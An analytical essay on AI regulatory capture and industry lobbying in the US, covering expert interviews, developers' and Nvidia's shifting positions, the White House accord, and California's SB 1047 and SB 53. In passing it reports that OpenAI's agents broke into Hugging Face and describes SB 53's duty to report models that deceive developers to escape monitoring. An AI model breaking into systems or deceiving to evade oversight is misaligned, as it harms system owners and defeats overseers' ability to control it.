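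Information management is easiest when few firms hold the information. In one example from the interviews, OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Academic capture has a similar cause, because universities can't afford the computing power for research on large models and so depend on the companies that own it. Funding can also be a source of influence. Vipra and Korinek published their study of market concentration through the Brookings Institution, which receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. Brookings discloses this and says that donations do not influence its findings. The study calls for regulating leading developers like public utilities, which those donors are unlikely to want, so a financial tie alone doesn't show that research is biased.

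The experts disagreed about the revolving door, in which people move between government and industry. Some thought it a minor problem that would grow once there were rules to interpret. One expert recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had moved to Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Another expected staff who write the first AI laws to be especially valuable to companies, because they will know both the laws and the people who enforce them.

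The table shows how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well the channel works. Wei and colleagues chose their interviewees partly by convenience, and showing them a list may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the AI industry's super PACs spent heavily on the 2026 elections, so donations would probably rank higher today.

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One said companies weren't yet trying to do this because they hadn't commercialised their products, which is no longer true. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars. That argument still holds for companies that want to become frontier developers, but not for smaller firms if a rule also applies to them.

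Most also thought that industry had not yet captured American AI policy, despite its strong influence. None suggested that companies were seeking capture by changing which institutions make the rules. Wei and colleagues had listed weak federal policy that overrides state law as one way this could happen. Less than three years later, preemption had become one of the main disputes over the FRONTIER Act.

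### The proposed remedies

Wei and colleagues stress technical expertise outside the companies above all. They recommend more money for government bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, public computing infrastructure, and non-industry funding for academics and auditors. Reporting and monitoring duties would let officials check what companies tell them. Advocacy groups should have access before anyone drafts a bill, because the first draft determines much of what follows.

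Suggested remedies for the revolving door include better pay for regulators, stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving government, and AI training for the ethics offices that review conflicts of interest. Strict limits have a drawback, since a regulator who can never work in the industry is less likely to understand it. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure rules alone would help much. Many saw no targeted remedy for officials' tendency to agree with people they admire or know socially.

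Adding technical expertise can also backfire if companies pay for it, and industry already funds some technical staff in Congress. One expert said that more technical expertise in congressional offices makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could be because technical staff recognise unworkable rules or because they share the industry's assumptions, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

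### What researchers have found since

In May 2026 Birhane and colleagues published a longer list of 27 ways in which companies and governments enable capture. They tested it on 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The largest groups were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and attempts to escape existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. Agenda-setting also came first in the 2024 interviews, so two quite different methods identified the same channel of influence.

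One study of the New York Times's AI coverage found that 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. Concentration partly explains this, because reporters covering a new frontier model have very few sources.

The 249 instances don't show how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure that. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a summary from the group that led the research, the articles came from the period around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Companies lobby and speak to the press more at such times. The study's definition of capture is also wider than the one Wei and colleagues used. It includes governments that weaken rules themselves, and some of those governments may have wanted weaker rules anyway.

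### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Many critics fear the opposite of what most of the 2024 interviewees feared. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, warns that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, because organisations with economic or political power can use rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Metcalf notes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety regulation. That support could help disguise a rule whose real effect is to burden small competitors, as in the alliance of bootleggers and Baptists described above.

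Companies might also use safety work to avoid binding rules. The legal scholar Tim Wu argued in 2003 that developers designed file-sharing networks to make copyright law hard to enforce. Building on his argument, Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies can use technology in a similar way. For example, a company may train a model on synthetic data and present this as good for privacy, while trying to avoid the rules on consent for personal data.

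Yew and Judge think that tests of dangerous capabilities can influence future laws. When companies develop the tests, they become the technical authority on safety and can point to voluntary commitments as an alternative to legislation. They can also argue for delay because the tests are immature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote during the debate over SB 1047 that the early state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

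Amodei may have been right about the science, and Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere. Both work with a Berkeley centre that studies AI safety, so they are hardly hostile to the field. Their argument suggests asking any company that wants to wait what evidence would persuade it that the tests were ready. A company that could name the evidence would be easier to believe than one whose answer kept changing.

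The AI Now Institute says that most efforts in the name of safety have been voluntary and industry-led, that they strengthened governments' ties to the companies, and that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms already occurring. It also notes that within 15 months of Altman telling Congress that regulation was essential, OpenAI was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

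SB 1047 also supports the main reply to the critics. It covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of advanced models, and a rule that exempts small firms is unlikely to drive them out of business through compliance costs. Large parts of the industry also fought the bill. If safety rules reliably suppressed small competitors, large developers should have welcomed a bill that established them as the responsible companies. Anthropic first opposed it, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it wasn't certain.

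The evidence fits a simpler account, in which large developers favor safety measures they control and resist those that others can enforce. If so, the critics are right to distrust voluntary schemes but have less reason to suspect binding rules that developers oppose. A binding rule that copies what the largest developers already do is harder to judge. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large companies might want such a rule because their competitors would have to pay to catch up.

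A law with a fixed computing threshold can come to cover much smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $17 million after five years. Ball (2025) raises this problem in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* and adds that computing thresholds can also miss frontier models. Legislators designed several of these thresholds before the appearance of "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run.

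A threshold based on spending avoids catching small firms as prices fall, but Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn’t* notes that such a threshold may miss cheaper models that are still dangerous. Ball would regulate the company rather than the model, so that the rules cover everything a frontier developer builds, including models it uses only internally. This would make it harder for developers to escape the rules by splitting the work among several smaller models.

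Weakening a rule doesn't necessarily help small firms. Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* criticises a plan to let companies process sensitive personal data for AI training if they adopt "appropriate" safeguards. A dominant company has lawyers who can decide what "appropriate" means and defend that interpretation in court, while a small one may be unable to document its safeguards and so hesitate to use the permission.

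### Could other groups capture an AI regulator?

Ball accepts that companies can capture a regulator, often without corruption, because officials find it hard not to defer to people who understand the technology better. But he thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers, financial advisers and media companies. These are some of the most powerful interest groups in the United States.

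Ball argues that a single regulator with authority over general-purpose models would give these groups one place to apply pressure. A medical association could ask it to require that a licensed doctor review all medical advice from a model. Patients might gain some protection, but they would lose cheap advice, and doctors would keep their fees. Ball thinks elected legislators should make such trade-offs openly and that a supposedly technical agency would hide them. The essay about teachers' unions described above comes from Ball's own newsletter, Hyperdimensional, so it is an earlier version of the same argument and doesn't count as independent support.

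His own example of how a profession might require human review, a bill in the Nevada legislature, weakens the case. If professions can already get such proposals into state bills, removing the regulator wouldn't stop them, and legislators who need votes and donations may be more receptive than civil servants. Congress could also limit a regulator's authority to catastrophic risks, although agencies sometimes try to extend their powers. Under that limit, a medical association would struggle to justify requiring a doctor's review as a way to prevent a biological attack.

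As an alternative, Ball proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The bodies would compete, so that lobbies could not all focus their pressure on one. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of such regulatory markets, also suggests that a variety of private regulators would be harder to capture than one public body. But it offers no model of capture, and it acknowledges that companies may find ways to reward regulators for approving their systems. If being first to market is valuable enough, those rewards could exceed anything the government offers the regulators.

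The small number of developers makes this problem worse. A certifier with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves for a more lenient rival, while a certifier with a thousand clients would typically lose far less. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence, but to do that well it would need much of the expertise that private certification was supposed to supply.

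Critics also object to the legal protection. The AI Now Institute objected that a California bill, SB 813, would let companies certify their own models as safe and then use the certificate as a defense in court. Under Ball's plan an outside body would issue the certificate, so only the concern about its use in court applies. If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, the victims might be unable to recover anything from the developer, even if the developer could have prevented the crime cheaply.

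### Why a few firms can be easier to govern

Ball and his critics are arguing over a small number of companies, which a government can inspect without a large new agency because it knows who they are and where to find their records. If six developers each needed a review every six months, inspectors would complete 12 reviews a year. Rules for thousands of developers would depend on random checks and companies' own reports. Standards that the leading firms adopt may also spread, since other companies tend to copy them.

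Concentration can also affect safety directly. A company with several close rivals may release a model early to avoid losing customers. Vipra and Korinek argue that a company with a larger market share has less reason to hurry and may bear more of the losses from an accident, so it could invest more in preventing one. They also warn that many businesses would then depend on the same model and be exposed to its flaws. A dominant company would also have more money and more reason to influence its regulator.

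Bargaining is simpler with a small group. The Trump administration invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to the White House to hear about a new framework for evaluating advanced models. Developers could choose to submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, according to an Axios report quoted by Techdirt. The administration did not plan to publish the framework. It could not have held a similar meeting with thousands of developers, and a group that large could not have kept the terms private.

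A government can reach agreements quickly when it deals with only a few companies. Outsiders would need to see the terms and the test results to check whether officials had obtained real concessions, and they may not have that access. Officials also need enough expertise to recognise a bad offer and enough alternative suppliers to refuse one.

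## What do AI developers, investors and chipmakers each want from regulation?

The few companies that can bargain collectively with the White House don't all want the same rules. A developer that sells access to a closed model, a company that gives its model away, a fund with shares in dozens of start-ups and a chipmaker would each lose from a different part of a safety law. Several of these companies have also changed their positions since 2025.

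A company may support a rule because its managers believe in it, because the rule hurts competitors more, or because it hopes to avoid a stricter one. It could issue the same press release in all three cases, so actions that require it to give something up are better evidence of its motive.

### OpenAI's move from voluntary to mandatory rules

OpenAI runs its models on servers it controls and charges for access. A yearly audit would cost it little compared with training a model, but the company could lose customers if a rule delayed a release.

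In March 2025 OpenAI wanted no binding federal safety rules. Its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed to the Trump administration that developers work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and in return get protection from state rules on frontier models, such as SB 1047. He argued that state laws would burden American companies more than Chinese ones, because states could enforce them more easily against domestic companies. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described a change across the leading companies, which had gone from asking for regulation to asking for help to grow and beat China.

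By June 2026, OpenAI accepted binding duties. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for yearly outside audits, whistleblower protection and, eventually, compulsory government tests before the release of the most capable models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates such models, would run the tests. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the proposal appeared in the same week as a draft House bill and meetings between Sam Altman and congressional leaders, so legislators had OpenAI's proposal while they were still deciding on their own.

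OpenAI went further on 9 September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. He wanted the rules to cover only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and exempt most open models. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal, although the June proposal already included compulsory testing. The main additions were a call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and support for four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously lobbied against.

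It is plausible that OpenAI reconsidered the bills out of conviction. Its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Lehane cited the recent jump in capabilities as the reason. Critics close to the White House suspect that the company wants to raise its competitors' costs. The exemption for small developers makes that motive less likely, though a company approaching the frontier would still have to pay for safeguards that OpenAI already has.

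OpenAI probably also wanted to avoid stricter rules. Several bills were taking shape in Congress, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may prefer predictable rules to an emergency law after the next accident. OpenAI backed the four California bills only after they had passed the legislature, and according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the governor signed two of them on the day of the announcement. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that favours light regulation.

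OpenAI has accepted duties to test and disclose, but it has not clearly accepted that a government may stop it from releasing a model. The September statement calls for governments to set standards for slowing down but does not specify who would enforce them. Support for a law that could delay OpenAI's own next release would be much stronger evidence of conviction.

### Why a company might want a rule that binds its rivals

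A company that wants to slow down may still refuse to do so alone. Suppose that two firms compete for $10 billion of profit. Each can release its next model now or wait six months to make it safer. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one waits, it gets $2 billion and the other gets $8 billion. Each rushed release also risks an accident that would damage the whole industry, costing each firm an expected $2 billion.

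| Profit after expected accident costs | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A: $5bn, B: $5bn | A: $0, B: $6bn |
| **A rushes** | A: $6bn, B: $0 | A: $1bn, B: $1bn |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 billion more by rushing. B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn $1 billion each, though they would have earned $5 billion each if both had waited.

A law that fined any firm $2 billion for rushing would solve the problem. Rushing while the other firm waited would then earn $4 billion instead of $6 billion, so waiting would pay better. Any fine above $1 billion would work if the firms were certain to pay it. If they had a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion. A promise with no penalty would not change any of the payoffs in the table.

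Both firms would gain from such a law, so it is consistent for them to lobby for it and rush in the meantime. But the table shows that a firm also does some good by waiting alone. If B rushes anyway, A gives up $1 billion by waiting and halves the number of rushed releases.

### Anthropic's two positions

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, but Anthropic has supported stricter rules for longer, although it hesitated over SB 1047. It opposed efforts to override state AI laws and pledged $20 million to Public First, the pro-regulation super PAC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

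In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the revised policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In terms of the table, Anthropic had promised to wait whatever B did, and now reserved the right to rush if B was close behind.

One can defend the change on safety grounds. If Anthropic thinks its competitors are less careful, it may believe that falling behind would leave them with the most capable models. Acting on this reasoning also protects Anthropic's large revenue, and any developer could use the same argument to justify continuing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked share prospectus in which the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could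 pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The revision is consistent with Anthropic's support for regulation, but it removes some of the best evidence that the support is sincere, because a company that would pause alone has to be willing to lose money. Other evidence remains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, which has made him unpopular with the president's supporters. Anthropic also defends the states' right to pass strict laws, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted only to avoid them. Competitive advantage is harder to rule out as a motive, since a firm with a reputation for safety can expect to do well under rules that test for safety.

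Both companies also have to worry about a foreign competitor that isn't bound by American law. If firms A and B waited while that competitor took their customers, they might earn less than if they had rushed. Lehane therefore asked for compatible international standards in the September statement.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google and Microsoft can afford compliance more easily than a company that sells only AI. Google also designs its own chips and owns part of Anthropic, so it earns some money even when customers choose a competitor's model. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and sells AI to businesses, so it has reason to care about legal duties on both developers and their customers.

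Developers have readily agreed on voluntary rules. A draft of Trump's June 2026 executive order would have given the government 90 days to examine new models before release. PPC Land reports that Trump delayed signing it after people in the industry objected, including David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI. The final order allowed 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026).

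A long review may disrupt a developer's own work as well as delay its sales. Under the framework that followed the order, a company's own employees would have limited access to a model during the review. A developer that relies on its newest model to write code or run experiments would not have full use of it until the review ended.

Meta's main business is advertising, so it can profit from a model without selling access to it. It has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download, so any rule that required a developer to monitor or switch off a model after release would hurt it. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state-level political contests in 2026, more than three times Anthropic's pledge.

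xAI's position depends heavily on its chief executive, Elon Musk. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, when Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, even though the bill would have applied to xAI as well. That was a costlier statement than the ones companies make about voluntary schemes.

### Start-ups, their investors and their trade group

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so they cannot recall a dangerous model or see how people are using it. A law requiring them to do either could make releasing open weights illegal. Rules that leave them out can also hurt them. Fortune (2026) reports that some were unsure whether they could submit their models for the voluntary federal review, and feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved".

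Start-ups that build products on other companies' models want low prices and a choice of suppliers. They would pay more if developers passed on the cost of audits. Most would gladly accept a law that applied only to a few large companies.

Investors in AI start-ups may oppose regulation even if it exempts small companies. Andreessen Horowitz, the richest venture capital firm in Silicon Valley, has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups such as the coding company Cursor. Its two founders are major donors to Leading the Future, which wants a single national approach to AI regulation. Exempting small companies gives a venture fund only limited protection, because such funds make most of their money from the few companies that become very large. Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of 50 start-ups. If 49 fail and its share of the other becomes worth $1 billion, the fund makes a profit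 of $500 million. A rule that affected only large companies and reduced the value of that share by 30% would cut the profit to $200 million, even though 49 of the 50 companies never had to comply.

Trade groups argue for what their members can agree on, often a single national standard. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Companies can also oppose a bill through a trade group without using their own names, so a company's silence doesn't mean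 it is neutral.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to assess whether it works, and have a board committee ensure that problems get fixed.

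The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. It also has no penalties or timetable. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting, as did Amazon's founder, but none of them signed, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

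Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started the AI industry pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped gather support. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

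The accord was a bargain that did not need approval from Congress. Trump, who had resisted new safety rules, could show that he had responded to a series of alarming incidents. The companies made a promise that no one can enforce, and in return Trump said publicly that they should police themselves. Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", but Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

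Signing the accord is weak evidence of conviction because the signatories had to change so little. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, claims that every leading developer already had all four layers in place. It also argues that the accord helps the signatories keep out competitors, because the accord's text says that the measures may later "make sense to codify" into law. But a voluntary promise places no burden on non-signatories, and a later law could exempt small developers.

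A wish to head off stricter laws best explains why Meta proposed the accord and Nvidia promoted it. It explains less about Anthropic and OpenAI, which had just asked for more regulation. They may have seen no reason to offend the president by refusing to promise what they were already doing. The accord could help supporters of binding rules, since a company that has agreed to hire an outside auditor will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are unworkable.

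### Nvidia and the fight over chip exports

Nvidia earns money when anyone, in any country, trains or runs a model on its chips. An audit law for developers would cost Nvidia almost nothing unless the law reduced demand for chips, but export controls take away customers. American developers have reason to support export controls, because chips sold to China help their Chinese competitors. In its June proposal, OpenAI asked the government to strengthen the controls and close loopholes, which would limit sales by Nvidia, one of the industry's most important suppliers.

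Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent much of 2025 trying to reopen the Chinese market. In August the White House agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. On 3 December Huang met Trump and then Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He said that he supported export controls but that China would not accept weakened chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). Congress left the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers priority, out of the annual defence bill. The same month, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more capable chip, in return for 25% of the revenue.

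Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Nvidia had also consulted Alibaba and ByteDance about the proposed licence terms, according to a Reuters report summarised in Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). It is unclear whether their advice changed the terms.

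Most Republicans said little about the approval until a scandal in the autumn of 2026. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a woman close to Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair with her but testified that he had not believed she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her by November. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members.

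The Nvidia scandal linked chip sales, a suspected smuggling route and the president's personal support for one executive. Members of both parties responded by trying to add export limits to the next defence bill. An opinion piece in The Business Times, *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, explains the main proposals. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block licences for sales to countries such as China, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location. Republican leaders had reason to hurry because Democrats would control both chambers from January and could then write stricter terms.

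Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to House members in private on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. He had said in November 2025 that Nvidia had found no diversion of its chips to China, but Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who attended the private session, said Huang now accepted that some had ended up there. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". At the Senate hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, said the door to China "must be slammed shut" if advanced chips were getting through (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

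Nvidia responded by adding a chief compliance officer and software to detect smuggling, and by requiring some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are. These steps may reduce smuggling and may also persuade Congress that it needn't go further. Huang still argues that shutting Nvidia out of China would give its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market where it could improve its chips. He has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but it could be right in the long run even if exports help Chinese developers now.

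Congress already broadly supported export controls in December 2025, when Nvidia got its approval. The company succeeded because the decision belonged to the administration and Huang had influence with the president. The scandal drew legislators' attention to the issue more than it changed their opinions, and so they began trying to take the decision away from the president. Trump was still defending Huang on the day of the Senate hearing.

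### Who wants what

The last column below is a judgement based on how consistent each actor has been and what its position has cost it.

| Actor | Main interest | Position in late 2026 | How firmly held |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Predictable rules and freedom to release models | Mandatory tests and audits for a few large developers | Moderately; it wanted only voluntary measures in March 2025 |
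| Anthropic | Keeping pace without having to slow down alone | Binding rules for frontier developers | Firmly on regulation, weakly on pausing alone |
| Google | Protecting a broad business that includes models and chips | Supports voluntary review and signed the accord | Uncertain; its recent commitments have cost it little |
| Microsoft | Selling AI to businesses and protecting its stake in OpenAI | Did not sign the accord | Uncertain |
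| Meta | Freedom to release models and use them in its own products | Self-regulation through the accord it drafted | Firmly, judging by its political spending |
| xAI | Keeping up with larger competitors | Signed the accord; Musk backed SB 1047 in 2024 | Depends on Musk |
| Open-weight developers | Being able to publish weights without losing customers | No duties they cannot meet, and no official preference for closed models | Firmly, because some rules would end their way of working |
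| Start-ups | Cheap access to models and low compliance costs | Exemption from frontier rules | Moderately; a secure exemption would satisfy many |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Large returns from a few very successful companies | One light national standard | Very firmly |
| Nvidia | Selling chips to as many customers as possible | Voluntary safety rules and access to China | Firmly on access, flexibly on compliance |
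| CCIA | Lower costs for its members | A national standard that replaces state laws | Firmly, despite repeated defeats |

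## Why did some American AI safety rules pass while others failed?

Company opposition does not by itself determine whether a bill becomes law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which several developers opposed, but Connecticut's governor signed a bill that the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto. The most useful comparison is between SB 1047 and SB 53, two California bills on frontier AI written by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

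### Two California bills

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have a safety protocol before training, a shutdown mechanism, risk assessments and outside audits, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The bill would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee compliance. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

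The bill's three sponsors had two aims, and the bill combined them. The Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, were concerned about catastrophic risk, while Economic Security Project Action wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed the bill, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which drew on anonymous sources among the supporters. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI argued in a letter that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California if the bill passed.

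Wiener amended SB 1047 in response to the industry's criticism, but this didn't satisfy his opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told legislators in *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former US House Speaker who represents San Francisco, also opposed it.

SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain what they do. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model it releases. The law sets no standard that the framework must meet.

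| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Meet safety requirements before training and release | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Power to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger |
| Developers in favour | xAI; Anthropic, with reservations | Anthropic |
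| Developers opposed in their own name | OpenAI, Google, Meta | None on the Senate's list |
| Final Senate vote | 30 to 9 | 29 to 8 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

The Senate voted almost identically on SB 1047 (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopaedia entry) and SB 53 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Both bills had faced much less resistance when the Senate first passed them, SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added to SB 53 the duty to publish frameworks.

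California's legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto of SB 1047 with a two-thirds majority in each chamber. The bill had enough votes in the Senate, but its 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 required. The legislature also had not overridden a governor in more than four decades. The outcome therefore depended on Newsom, so any explanation has to identify what changed for him between the two bills.

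### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024) gave three main objections to the bill. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, even if nobody was using it in a risky setting. He also wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He did not dispute the danger, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

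If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it covered only the largest models, he should have vetoed SB 53 too, but he signed it even though it has the same limit. At the time, Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held this objection, because opponents had wanted assurances that small developers would be exempt and supporters had readily given them. Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, more cautiously thought that Newsom must at least have found it politically useful to criticise compute thresholds. He predicted that using them would hurt future bills, but this did not happen, at least in California.

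Newsom's other two objections are easier to reconcile with his later signature. A requirement to publish and follow a framework imposes no fixed standard on a model's basic functions, and by 2025 he could cite an expert report.

Newsom may also have had motives that a governor wouldn't put in a written message. Astral Codex Ten suspected that he was influenced by Ron Conway, an investor and longtime ally who gave $200,000 to the campaign against Newsom's recall in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The donation shows that Conway had access, but not that he changed Newsom's mind. Conway's earlier help also can't explain why Newsom decided differently in 2025, since he owed Conway as much then as in 2024.

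### Four explanations for the signature

The text of SB 53 supports the view that Newsom signed it because its duties were weaker. Even this bill, which followed the expert report, had been stronger before September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists many changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They removed outside audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered and ended whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers would send assessments of models they use internally to a state office in confidence instead of publishing them.

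Legislators also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. However, they must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, an essay critical of the industry, therefore goes too far in concluding that developers need not report anything until someone has died or a catastrophe has occurred.

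A second explanation is the report that Newsom commissioned on the day of the veto. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. Newsom (2025) called the report a "roadmap" in his signing message.

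The report probably made signing easier because it answered Newsom's demand for evidence. The industry also could not easily dismiss Li as an author, because she had published an article against SB 1047 and founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents. But the report doesn't explain all of the later concessions. It advised legislators to make sure thresholds could adapt over time, yet the September amendments replaced the attorney general's power to change them with a yearly report to the legislature. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the stronger version. In a statement released by the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that the governor influenced the text before it reached his desk.

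A third explanation is that companies changed their positions. Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, and no frontier developer appears on the Senate's list of opponents. The list does include the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, but the Assembly committee recorded that all three would drop their opposition in return for further amendments. Newsom could therefore sign the bill without a public fight against OpenAI, Google and Meta.

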